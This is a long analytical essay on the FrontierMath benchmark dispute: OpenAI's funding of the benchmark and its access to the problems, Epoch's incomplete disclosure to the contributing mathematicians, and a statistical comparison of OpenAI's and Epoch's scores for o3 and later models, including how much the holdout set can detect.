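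Marcus asked whether OpenAI had applied "data augmentation techniques", which turn a set of examples into many similar ones, to the FrontierMath material it had. A company could, for instance, take a problem about counting points on curves, generate a thousand others that can be solved with the same theorem, and train on those. It could then truthfully say that it had not trained on FrontierMath.

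### OpenAI's denial and the other replies

According to the text that bruce reproduces, McAleese answered that OpenAI "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". He also denied that OpenAI had trained on anything derived from, inspired by or aimed at FrontierMath, a denial that covers the practice material Marcus had asked about.

He based his confidence on the order of events. He said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed o3's training data, and looked at o3's FrontierMath results only after it had picked the version of the model to announce. If so, the problems could not have got into the training data, and the results could not have influenced the choice of version. The same order makes it very unlikely that OpenAI used a grader in o3's training, though the broader denial matters more than the dates on this point.

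OpenAI could still have looked at the scores before choosing the test-time settings, such as how many attempts to combine into one answer. There is no evidence that it did, but the possibility is particularly relevant to the 25.2% figure because that score came from "aggressive" settings that OpenAI never fully described.

McAleese's account is specific enough that a whistleblower or a leaked log could disprove it, which makes it more credible than a general assurance. But it came from the company itself, and outsiders could not check it. meemi conceded in response that, if the denial was true, passing on the rumour about validation had been wrong and misleading.

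The timing also supports McAleese. Epoch only began building the benchmark in about September 2024, when, according to Scientific American, it hired Glazer to work on it. meemi thought that this alone left OpenAI very little time to use the problems for o3. The delivery date Besiroglu gave, early December, leaves even less, under three weeks before the announcement. That is enough time to run a test and adjust its settings, but not to change much in the training of a large model. Rao had written that OpenAI had all the data "from the beginning", but the delivery figures contradict both the amount and the timing.

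None of this covers later models, since McAleese spoke about o1 and o3, and OpenAI had more opportunity to use the problems the longer it kept them. For later models, the safeguards Besiroglu had mentioned were the holdout set, which could reveal overfitting once it was finished, and the verbal agreement not to train on the problems.

Few commenters put much trust in the verbal agreement. Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI safety, told Epoch to get it in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. One of the mathematicians who had written problems replied that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring either, because nobody could check whether OpenAI was keeping it, and developers often don't notice that they are training on test data. Another reader agreed, but thought a written commitment would still have some value because it would expose OpenAI to more legal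 risk than a vague conversation if an employee later revealed a breach.

The arrangement was lopsided because Epoch needed written permission to share even one problem with anyone else, while OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. bruce asked what Epoch had done to get a stronger promise before signing, given that OpenAI would own the problems. bruce also asked how Epoch interpreted the promise, which could forbid only literal training or anything with much the same effect.

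Some people thought OpenAI's own interests were a better safeguard than any promise. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* calls the dataset too valuable to memorise, since a company that trained on it would lose one of its few ways to measure progress on hard mathematics. This is a good argument against contamination, but it doesn't rule out tuning, because a company that values a test as a measure of progress will want to use it. meemi made this point when McAleese wrote that hard, uncontaminated benchmarks were "incredibly valuable". meemi named marketing and guiding development as possible uses, and invited readers to suggest valuable ones that don't guide development at all.

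Another objection was that OpenAI gained little from this that it couldn't have got elsewhere. In the comments under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one reader asked why the company couldn't set aside part of its own training material as a validation set, or else take a bit more time and hire mathematicians itself. The essay's author doubted that leftover training material would work as well, but granted that OpenAI could have commissioned problems directly if the mathematicians had been equally willing to work for it.

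The objection is convincing about the speed of AI progress, because OpenAI could easily afford 300 problems. The objection is a weaker defense of the benchmark as a public measure, because OpenAI did in effect commission its own validation set, which the public then took for an independent test. The author's proviso about willing mathematicians leads to a complaint that has little to do with o3's score.

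### What the contributors thought they were working on

Epoch let dozens of mathematicians write problems for OpenAI without telling them so. They would have reason to complain of being misled even if everything McAleese wrote was true and o3's 25.2% was obtained entirely honestly. If Epoch had told them everything at the start, they would have had no such complaint, even if OpenAI had gone on to cheat.

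Some of them cared because of their beliefs about AI. According to plex, some contributors probably thought they were helping to build a test that would give warning when AI became dangerously capable. A test that OpenAI could use in development might instead help AI become dangerous sooner. Samin made a similar point about mathematicians who distrust OpenAI or don't want to help make AI more capable at all.

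meemi also noted that many people accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would from a company. Epoch looked like a good cause that people might work for at a lower rate. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $4.1 million grant in April 2024 from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. A mathematician who spent days on a problem for a few hundred dollars might have asked OpenAI for much more. meemi considered this a minor point compared with the secrecy.

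The Decoder reports that the non-disclosure agreements covered only the confidentiality of the problems, so they did not forbid contributors to discuss who was paying. But contributors did not know enough to ask about the funding. They took care to keep their problems off Google's servers while Epoch delivered the same problems to OpenAI.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician who wrote one of the questions, described a positive experience and did not feel misled. Another contributor commented on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that it had been clear from the beginning, "reading between the lines", that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. This contributor had judged that the project struck a worse balance between AI safety and capabilities than their other research, and had drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it. They later thought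 that staying had been the right decision, though it was unclear whether the work did good or harm.

It is unclear from these accounts how many of the mathematicians would have refused. Hong spoke to six, out of more than 60 by Epoch's count or about 100 by meemi's, and most of the six were unsure. People with a grievance are also more likely to talk to someone collecting grievances. But the complaint doesn't depend on whether most of the mathematicians would have refused. Those who would have refused lost the chance to do so, and even the contributor who guessed correctly had to decide without knowing.

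It is harder to say whether Epoch kept quiet on purpose. One LessWrong commenter suspected that it had avoided the subject because it knew some mathematicians would turn down work for OpenAI. meemi, who had started the dispute, was more charitable, suggesting that Epoch had perhaps twenty employees and that the people recruiting mathematicians may not have been in the meetings with OpenAI, while those who knew the terms may not have thought about how contributors would react. Epoch did tell some contributors about the lab funding, which suggests confusion more than a policy of concealment. It also means that somebody at Epoch knew contributors might want to be told.

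Epoch did not contest the complaint. Besiroglu wrote in his first reply that openness with contributors should have been "a non-negotiable part of our agreement with OpenAI". In his later statement to thezvi, he admitted that Epoch's incomplete disclosures had "created a misleading impression about the benchmark's independence", and he apologised for the poor communication and any mistrust it had caused. Epoch AI said it was contacting the mathematicians individually and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they agreed to take part.

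meemi welcomed some of this but thought the clarification understated the problem. Epoch had written that it hadn't communicated "clearly enough" about OpenAI. In fact, the benchmark's reputation rested partly on the claim that unpublished problems eliminated worries about contamination, and Epoch did not address that claim. The criticism is fair. Vague wording might explain why readers were unsure who had the problems, but most readers had been quite sure, and wrong. Today the benchmark's page carries a notice from Epoch AI that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

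### The case for taking the money

Hardly anyone in the dispute argued that Epoch should have refused OpenAI's money. One commenter under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* saw no problem with a safety organisation taking money from an AI lab, "as long as you don't claim otherwise". The essay's author agreed, and asked only for more openness and more careful planning. Another reader, who had assumed that FrontierMath was private, wrote on LessWrong that the concealment was a worry, but the money and the access were not.

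The commenter under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* also explained why a group like Epoch might want an AI laboratory involved. Epoch tries to forecast AI progress, so it needs companies to report results on a test it trusts. It could keep the problems private and do all the testing itself, but it might not be able to afford to get each model's best performance. The commenter estimated that OpenAI's run on the ARC puzzles cost about $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI but equal to the salaries of two or three Epoch researchers.

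Epoch AI writes that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that some of its projects, including FrontierMath, may help advance it. It takes on such projects if their main purpose is to improve public understanding. When choosing partners, it considers whether the work will be public and whether Epoch will have full editorial control over what it publishes.

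Critics such as plex accepted that information about AI progress has value but doubted that FrontierMath provided enough of it to justify the help it gave OpenAI. Another commenter thought the benefits of informing the world probably outweighed that help, but agreed that Epoch had made a mistake. They disagreed partly about how much the benchmark speeds up research, which nobody had measured, and partly about whether people would do anything useful with the information.

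The contract let Epoch test any model and publish the result, even if it reflected badly on OpenAI, its sponsor. For readers who only wanted to know how good o3 was, this was the most valuable part of the contract. In *AI #100*, thezvi describes the relaxed view of the affair as a belief that OpenAI probably wouldn't cheat, and that everyone would learn the truth soon enough anyway. In January 2025 Epoch could not yet check o3's performance independently, because OpenAI had not released the model and the holdout set was unfinished.

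## OpenAI's reported scores against Epoch's own tests, from January 2025

### o3-mini at 32% and 11%

At the end of January 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini, the smaller of the two models it had shown in December. OpenAI reported that the model solved more than 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, using its high reasoning setting and a Python tool. Epoch tested the public version on the same reasoning setting and got 11%.

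*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives both figures and a third, 20%, for o3-mini with eight tries at each problem. Glazer pointed out in the comments that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's 11% is close to OpenAI's lower score for o3-mini, so the two testers roughly agreed on what the model could do under ordinary conditions. It was unclear how OpenAI had got 32%.

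The Python tool can't fully explain the difference in scores, because Epoch's scaffold has one too. Glazer had the model's reasoning from the 32% run and described it as extremely long. In it, o3-mini argued with itself, caught many of its errors and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. He was "pretty sure" that the public had no way to get that level of performance from the model.

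OpenAI and Epoch also got different results by tier. OpenAI reported more than 28% on Tier 3, barely less than on the whole set. Epoch found that o3-mini, on the medium setting, did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3, as expected if the tiers reflect difficulty. But Tier 3 had only about 45 problems in the version OpenAI used, so 28% is about 13 correct answers, with a standard error of almost 7 points. The model's real success rate on Tier 3 could easily have been 20%.

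One mathematician who had written problems for the benchmark said it was exhausting to try to find out how well any given model did on it. The two scores for o3-mini differed by a factor of three, and outsiders had little information to help them choose between them.

### Epoch's test of o3

OpenAI released o3 and a newer small model, o4-mini, in April 2025, and Epoch published its results for both on 18 April. Crouse (2025) reported in TechRepublic that o3 scored about 10% and o4-mini between 15% and 19%. o3-mini scored one point higher than o3, but that difference is not meaningful on a test of this size.

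Many people had been waiting for an independent check of OpenAI's 25.2%, and now the independent score was less than half as high.

Epoch ran o3 on all 290 problems in the private set, so this was not a holdout test. The set, named "FrontierMath-2025-02-28-Private", contains every problem except the ten that Epoch published, though one LessWrong commenter at first took it to be the part that Epoch kept from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems and the solutions to 237.

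The test therefore showed how the released version of o3 scores when someone other than OpenAI runs it. But OpenAI's access to the problems could have raised Epoch's score too, so the test could not show whether that access had helped the model.

Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's tests of o3 and o3-mini. Epoch suggests three reasons why its own results were lower: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, may have used more test-time compute, and ran the models on an earlier set of 180 problems. OpenAI also changed o3 before releasing it. Chance or contamination could also explain the difference.

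### Chance

A model that would solve a share p of an endless supply of similar problems will not score exactly p on a test of n problems. The standard error, which is the typical size of the miss, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is 3.2 percentage points for OpenAI's 25.2% on 180 problems and 1.8 points for Epoch's 10% on 290 problems. For independent scores, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which here is about 3.7 points.

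o3's 15-point gap is four times the standard error. If o3 had been equally good in both tests, a gap this wide would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Chance is even less likely to explain o3-mini's gap of 21 points, which has a standard error of about 4. The formula somewhat overstates the error because the two testers used many of the same problems, so some of the chance variation affected both scores alike.

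### The change of problem set

A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means that o3 solved about 45 of them. If all 180 had carried over unchanged into the later set, and o3 had solved none of the problems Epoch added, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 16%, which is still six points above Epoch's result.

The figure could be lower if the 45 problems o3 solved included some of the ten that Epoch published and therefore left out of the private set. If o3 solved all ten, it would have 35 correct answers left, or 12%. That is close enough to 10% for chance to explain the difference, but it requires two unlikely assumptions. The model would have to have solved all ten published problems in December, and then none of about 120 new ones, despite solving a fifth of the remaining old ones. If it solved just one in ten of the new problems, its score would be back at 16%.

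The new problems seem to have been harder on average. Tier 3 grew from about 25% of the benchmark in December to about 40% of the finished base set. If the published tier shares are exact, Epoch added 15 problems in Tier 1, 30 in Tier 2 and 75 in Tier 3.

The shares of Tier 1 and Tier 2 both shrank by a fifth, so even if o3 solved nothing in Tier 3, the new mix would lower its score by only a fifth, from 25% to 20%. Glazer had said that o3 solved some Tier 3 problems, so the real drop should be smaller. Based on the Tier 3 score OpenAI published for o3-mini, the new mix would lower that model's overall score from 32% to about 31%.

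These estimates assume that Epoch kept the original 180 problems and that the new problems in each tier were about as hard as the old ones. The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists versions with 180 problems on 26 November 2024, 197 (including a duplicate) on 4 December, and 300 on 28 February 2025. Epoch seems to have added problems to the existing set, but it may also have replaced or rewritten some. If it removed many easy ones, the change of set would explain more of the gap.

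The faulty problems found in the 2026 audit are unlikely to explain much of the gap between OpenAI's scores and Epoch's, because an error in a problem that both testers used would tend to lower both scores.

### More compute

The simplest explanation for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores comes from OpenAI's December chart. The dark part of o3's bar reached about 7 or 8%. If that was its score with a single attempt at each problem, as in OpenAI's earlier charts, then more generous settings raised the same model's score on the same problems by about 17 points, which is more than the whole gap.

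On this reading, Epoch's 10% is slightly higher than the comparable figure from December, which most of the press ignored, but chance can explain the difference. The released o3 would then be about as good at the benchmark as the December version was under similar conditions.

This interpretation is less certain because OpenAI never explained this chart's shading. But o3-mini's scores follow a similar pattern, with one near Epoch's and another about three times as high. In that case, Glazer could see from the model's reasoning that OpenAI had let it work for much longer than users can.

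Epoch AI says that until November 2025 it limited models to 100,000 tokens per problem, which was comparatively strict. A model can use up much of that in a single attempt if it reasons, runs code, finds a mistake and starts again. OpenAI has not disclosed how many tokens o3 used on FrontierMath in December 2024. On the ARC puzzles, OpenAI had sampled up to 1,024 answers per task from o3.

More attempts alone may not account for o3-mini's 32%. Its pass@8 was 20%, and a majority vote over the same eight answers could not have scored higher. So OpenAI must have gained something from the Python tool, longer reasoning within each attempt, or voting over many more answers.

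### A different model

Epoch also tested a different version of o3 from the one OpenAI had shown in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize. The December version, which ARC Prize calls o3-preview, handled only text. The released version also accepts images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that o3-preview's level of test-time compute was not available in the released o3.

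Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave a similar account. Zhou said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use, so its benchmark results might differ from those in the December demonstration. According to Candid.Technology, Zhou said the changes made the model "more cost efficient" and "more useful in general".

ARC Prize tested both versions on its own puzzles. In December, o3-preview scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with much more. In April, the released o3 scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On the high setting, it often failed to return an answer, and ARC Prize left those results off its leaderboard.

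This is the best outside evidence that a large drop between December and April was not peculiar to FrontierMath. A different organisation had checked both scores itself, on a benchmark OpenAI had not paid for, and found that the released model fell 23 points short of even the cheaper December run. (Seven of those points could come from puzzles that o3 failed to return on the medium setting, which ARC Prize counted as wrong.)

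The drop on ARC may also come from a difference in training data. OpenAI said that it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in o3-preview's training, but had not directly trained the released o3 on ARC. ARC Prize's figures cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effects of less compute and different tuning. They show that the two versions of o3 performed very differently on ARC, but not how much of the FrontierMath gap comes from the change of model.

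When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published scores for several older models. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the released o3 a FrontierMath score of 15.8%, on the high reasoning setting and with only a Python tool. This is far below the 25.2% OpenAI had reported for the December version.

About nine of the 15 points therefore disappear when OpenAI tests its released model under more ordinary conditions. Those nine points could reflect less compute, a changed model or different problems, but they don't come from a disagreement between OpenAI and Epoch. The remaining gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's results is about six points.

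OpenAI did not say which problems it used in August. All five FrontierMath scores in its table correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 240, with 38 correct for o3 and 63 for GPT-5. The private set also has 240 problems without the planned holdout set of 50. This may be a coincidence, and averages over several runs could produce the same percentages. But the scores don't fit single runs on the old set of 180, so OpenAI had probably moved to a set closer to the one Epoch uses.

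### Different scaffolds

A score of 15.8% on 240 problems has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The six-point gap that remains for the released o3 is about twice the standard error of the difference. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so chance might explain some or all of it.

The scaffold is another possible explanation. According to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark, with ARC Prize's own scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's. That gap of 37 points is more than twice as wide as the one for o3, and both results came from ARC Prize. A scaffold may not matter as much on FrontierMath, where the model gets a written question and has to return a single answer, but a small fraction of that effect would explain a difference of six points.

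The scaffold also includes tools. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent, its system that can search the web, on FrontierMath 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the runs. The system solved 27% of the private problems in one run and 49% at least once across all 16. It solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any run, probably because some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure results that a search can find. According to OpenAI's August table, the models had only Python, so web search can't explain the gap there. OpenAI gave no list of tools for the December score.

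Epoch's token limit may also have lowered o3's score, since GPT-5 gained four points when Epoch raised the limit tenfold. Epoch's current instructions to the model include the number of tokens it has. If the earlier ones did too, a model might have given up a long calculation to stay within the limit.

The reasoning setting matters somewhat less. Epoch measured 25% for GPT-5 on medium and 27% on high. In 2025 it discovered that a bug had made some of its runs on high use medium instead. Epoch describes the bug in connection with GPT-5 and does not mention o3, so it is unclear whether the bug affected the April result.

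The o4-mini scores are evidence against attributing o3's lower score to Epoch's settings. Epoch measured o4-mini at between 15% and 19% in April, and OpenAI reported 15.4% in August. If Epoch's scaffold and token limit had lowered o3's score by six points, they would probably have lowered o4-mini's too. The settings may have suited o4-mini better, for instance if o3 tended to reason at greater length. It is also possible that o3 scored lower by chance.

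Epoch's scores are not an exact measure of ability either. When it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, 21 of the 290 problems failed repeatedly because of errors connecting to Google's servers, and Epoch marked them all incorrect. The model scored 10%, so it would probably have solved about two of the 21. Failures at that rate lower a weak model's score by less than a percentage point, but they would lower the score of a model that solves half the problems by more than three.

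### Contamination and tuning

Training on the problems OpenAI owned is a poor explanation for the gap between its reported 25% and Epoch's lower score. Epoch used many of the same problems, and a model that had learned their answers in training would do well on them no matter who ran the test.

Contamination could explain the gap only if the December version had trained on the problems and the released version had not. The delivery date and McAleese's account of the training make that very unlikely. By April, OpenAI had held the problems for more than four months, so if either version benefited from training on them, it should have been the later one, which scored lower.

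The written reasoning from o3-mini's 32% run also counts against simple memorisation, because it contains long stretches of trial, error and backtracking that a model with stored answers would not need. This evidence is limited, since it comes from o3-mini, not o3, and a model trained on worked solutions might reproduce their methods without copying the answers.

Tuning against the test would better explain the gap. If OpenAI tried several ways of combining o3's attempts and reported the one with the best FrontierMath score, that would raise its own result but not Epoch's. McAleese's denial covered the choice of model but not clearly the choice of test-time settings.

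Even so, this could account for only a small part of the difference. If OpenAI tried five equally good settings on 180 problems, the highest score would beat the average by less than four points through chance, and by even less if the settings tended to succeed on the same problems, as they surely would. Tuning could add more if some settings were better than others, but then most of the gain would come from the better settings rather than from chance. There is no evidence that OpenAI did any of this.

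None of this rules out contamination in o3's results. OpenAI's access could have inflated both scores by similar amounts, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Whether OpenAI misreported the score

OpenAI did not give a false number, as far as anyone can tell. Chen said in December that the result came from "aggressive" test-time settings. The chart also showed a lower score, and Epoch's result four months later was close to it. In the week of the release, OpenAI also told ARC Prize and the public that the model had changed.

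But a viewer in December could hardly have worked out that the released version of o3 might solve only a tenth of the problems. The presentation drew attention to the higher score, and OpenAI could easily have labeled the lower one.

OpenAI added to the confusion by calling both versions "o3", so people reasonably expected the score to apply to the product. ARC Prize dealt with this by calling the earlier version o3-preview. OpenAI never released that version with the compute it had used in December, so outsiders have had no way to reproduce the 25.2%. The score is plausible, but accepting it requires trusting OpenAI's report.

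Gaps this large are unusual. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and compared its results with the developers' own scores. Every reported score was within three points of Epoch's, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%.

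Epoch noted that a developer could inflate its GPQA score by taking a majority vote over many answers, but found no evidence that any had. The analysis covers only one model per company, and Epoch's scores have standard errors of two to three points, so it would miss small exaggerations but not one of 15 points. OpenAI and Epoch can therefore get very similar results when they test similar versions of a model under similar conditions, which is another reason to attribute the o3 gap to the unusual conditions of the December test.

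### Whether the gap lasted

On FrontierMath, too, the two testers' scores soon came together.

| Model | OpenAI's score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | over 32% | 11% |
| o3, December 2024 version | 25.2% | no test |
| o3, released version | 15.8% | about 10% |
| o4-mini | 15.4% | 15–19% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 26.3% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.3% | above 40% |

In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 26.3% on the high setting. Epoch, using its ordinary token limit, got 27% on the same setting. This time Epoch's score was higher, but the difference was much smaller than the sampling error.

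The difference from December 2024 is mostly in what OpenAI chose to report. Its GPT-5 score came from a model that customers could use the same day, and OpenAI named the reasoning setting and tool it used. If OpenAI had again reported its most compute-intensive run, the gap might well have returned, because GPT-5 solved far more problems over many attempts than in one.

On 13 November 2025, Epoch raised its token limit for all models from 100,000 to a million, explaining that models were increasingly running out of tokens before they finished. The change removed one reason a developer's score might be higher than Epoch's. It also made Epoch's older results harder to compare with its newer ones, because Epoch reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. Part of any apparent progress from o3's 10% in April 2025 to a score from 2026 may come from the extra tokens.

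OpenAI released GPT-5.2 a month later. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 40.3% on Tiers 1–3 with a Python tool and the maximum reasoning effort. The news site Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2 scored above 40% on its top two reasoning settings, apparently according to Epoch's leaderboard. Aigazine is a weak source for the comparison and its figure is imprecise, but the result fits the pattern. Epoch's own log shows that it tested GPT-5.2 on those two settings, at least on Tier 4.

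By the end of 2025, OpenAI's published FrontierMath scores were a fair guide to what Epoch would find. This agreement shows that OpenAI was not exaggerating how its models did on these problems. It is much weaker evidence of how they would do on problems OpenAI had never had, since Epoch was still testing mostly on problems whose solutions the company owned and could read. To measure that, Epoch has to score the held-out problems separately, as it later did for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 42% of those in Tiers 1–3 and 52% of the other problems in those tiers.

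## What the holdout set can detect and what it has shown, 2025 to 2026

GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points lower on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 than on the rest. Overfitting would produce a gap in this direction, but how strongly the gap suggests overfitting depends on how many problems Epoch held out and how it chose them.

### What Epoch withholds

OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch withholds the other 53 solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* puts OpenAI's share at 247 of 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 30 of 50 in Tier 4 because it also counts the twelve public samples.

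Epoch AI does not seem to have announced when it finished either holdout set. In January 2025, it wrote that it was still finalising the one for the base set. According to the data file names on its benchmark page, the full problem sets date from 28 February 2025 for Tiers 1–3 and 1 July 2025 for Tier 4. The Tiers 1–3 holdout therefore probably existed when Epoch tested o3 in April.

Epoch also doesn't seem to have said whether it chose the holdout problems at random. It apparently didn't draw them from the whole base set, because OpenAI already had about 200 of the 300 problems when the two organisations agreed on a holdout. The held-out problems had to come from the last 100 or so. Those were probably harder than average, since Tier 3 grew from about a quarter of the benchmark to about 40% as the set went from 180 problems to 300.

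If Epoch picked 53 problems at random from that late batch, about 33 would be in Tier 3, 13 in Tier 2 and 7 in Tier 1. Suppose, using invented success rates, that a model solves 75% of Tier 1, 55% of Tier 2 and 30% of Tier 3, whether or not its maker has the solutions. It would score about 50% on the problems OpenAI has solutions to and 42% on the held-out ones. Epoch may have matched the tiers when it chose the 53, but if it didn't, the order in which the mathematicians finished their problems could alone produce a gap of eight points.

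The current size of the holdout is uncertain. The corrections of June 2026 removed five problems from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but gives no new counts. The Tier 4 holdout could now have 13 to 20 problems, depending on which seven Epoch removed.

### Questions without answers

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that the plan for Tiers 1–3 created only the illusion of a holdout. If Epoch could get mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to do the same, or pay the original authors for their solutions. Romer compared the company to a rich student who gets every exam question in advance and hires people to help with the answers, which is unfair even if a few of the questions come without an answer sheet.

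Solutions to all 53 problems would have cost about $16,000 to $53,000 at the rates Epoch advertised for writing problems ($300 to $1,000 each), so money would not have been an obstacle.

By 2026 a company might be able to answer the 53 holdout problems without mathematicians, by running its strongest model many times on each statement and keeping the answers that most attempts agree on. Some of these answers would be wrong, but hiding the solutions protects the benchmark less as models get better at finding them.

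Romer's argument is correct about a company that sets out to cheat, but most of the worries in January 2025 were about less deliberate behaviour. A file of solutions can end up in training data by accident, or researchers can get into the habit of scoring every experimental model on the benchmark. Withholding the solutions makes both much harder. To get around this, someone at OpenAI would have to commission the missing solutions, and the people who wrote them might later talk about it.

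Romer also predicted that nobody would let Glazer assess o3 independently, but Epoch tested it less than three months later and has published held-out results for three newer OpenAI models. The Tier 4 holdout meets Romer's main objection, because OpenAI did not receive the problem statements. But Epoch still has to send them to OpenAI whenever it tests one of the company's models.

### Exposure during testing

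When Epoch tests a model on its maker's servers, a company that keeps records will have each problem's statement and at least one attempted solution. If the model solved a problem, the records include the correct answer but don't mark it as correct. Someone with records from several runs could often guess which answers were correct by checking where the runs agreed.

The Hacker News commenter who had thought it unlikely that a company would take questions from its logs discussed the possibility again in the comments under meemi's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The commenter still put the odds at two to one or better against OpenAI doing this, citing the risk to its reputation, discomfort among employees, the chance of a whistleblower and internal privacy rules, but was less confident than before because OpenAI seemed to be "internally a mess". Another reader pointed out that OpenAI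 offers business customers a service that keeps little or no record of their data.

Epoch takes precautions with some companies. Epoch AI says that when it tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, four evaluators entered all 350 problems into Google's app by hand over several days, with the settings that let Google store conversations and train on them turned off. It also says it ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers "for data security". This is possible only when a developer releases the model itself for others to run, which OpenAI does not do with its leading models.

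Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro through OpenAI's website, and its reports on those tests do not mention the privacy settings. By the time it tested GPT-5.4 Pro, the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems had passed through OpenAI's systems many times. They remained secret only if OpenAI had not kept them or had not looked at them.

Grading can also reveal answers. Epoch AI graded OpenAI's 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent but does not say whether it returned a mark for each problem or only a total. OpenAI would have learned the final answer to every held-out problem the system solved in any run if it received individual marks, but very little about the held-out problems if it received only a total.

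### The published splits

Epoch has published separate results for at least three models. The percentages for GPT-5.4 Pro correspond to the whole numbers of problems in the table.

| Model | Tier | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out | Gap in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, best of two runs | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 | 0.03 |
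| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 | 0.2 |

A positive gap means that the model did better on the problems OpenAI has solutions to, as it would if it had overfit to them. The p-values, from Fisher's exact test, give the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the solved problems were distributed at random between the two parts. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

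In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its grading program and credited GPT-5 Pro with one more solved problem than it had reported in October 2025. It did not say whether that problem was in the holdout set. Either way, the model solved a larger share of the held-out problems than of the rest.

### Why Tier 4 leans the other way

GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. If these had been a random selection, about six would have come from the holdout, but ten did. Ten or more would happen by chance about 2% of the time, and adding the equally unlikely splits in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value just under 0.03.

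Having the solutions should not make a model worse at the problems, so overfitting can't explain this. The held-out problems are probably easier for these models. That could happen even if Epoch assigned them at random, because a random split of only 48 problems can easily put more of the easy ones on one side. Errors could also contribute if they are more common in the 28 problems that OpenAI has, since a model that hasn't seen a faulty answer key is almost certain to be marked wrong.

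The three Tier 4 results all lean the same way, but they are not independent evidence, because the models attempted the same problems and mostly solved the same ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that earlier models had solved 13 of the problems and that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those. If the easy problems happen to be in the holdout, every model will do better there.

Epoch AI accurately described GPT-5.2 Pro's result as "no evidence of over-fitting", but the result is not good evidence against overfitting either. Suppose OpenAI's access had helped the model with two of the five problems it solved outside the holdout. Without that help, it would have solved 3 of those 28 problems, and its score on the holdout would have been 39 percentage points higher than its score on the rest, instead of 32. Nobody could distinguish these cases without knowing how much easier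 the held-out problems are.

### How large a gap the test could find in Tiers 1–3

The base set has more problems, but the holdout is still small. If a model solves a share p of the problems in both parts, the standard error of the gap between its two scores is

√(p(1 − p)(1/237 + 1/53)).

For GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved half the problems overall, the standard error of the gap is 7.6 percentage points. The observed gap of about 10 points is 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one in five or six tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 25 points. Epoch AI is right that the difference is not statistically significant, but the data are about as consistent with a large benefit from OpenAI's access as with no benefit.

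An observed gap has to reach about 15 points to count as significant. Random error can make the observed gap smaller than the real one, so the real gap has to be about 21 points, or 2.8 standard errors, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is the usual standard. The test would detect a real gap of 10 points only about one time in four, and a gap of 5 points about one time in ten.

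The 53 held-out problems contribute more than four fifths of the variance (the square of the standard error). Even if OpenAI had solutions to thousands more problems, the standard error would fall only from 7.6 to 6.9 points. To detect a 10-point gap reliably, Epoch would need about 390 problems in each part, nearly 800 in total.

Averaging over many runs of the same model would remove only the part of the variance that arises because a model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. The rest arises because some problems are harder than others.

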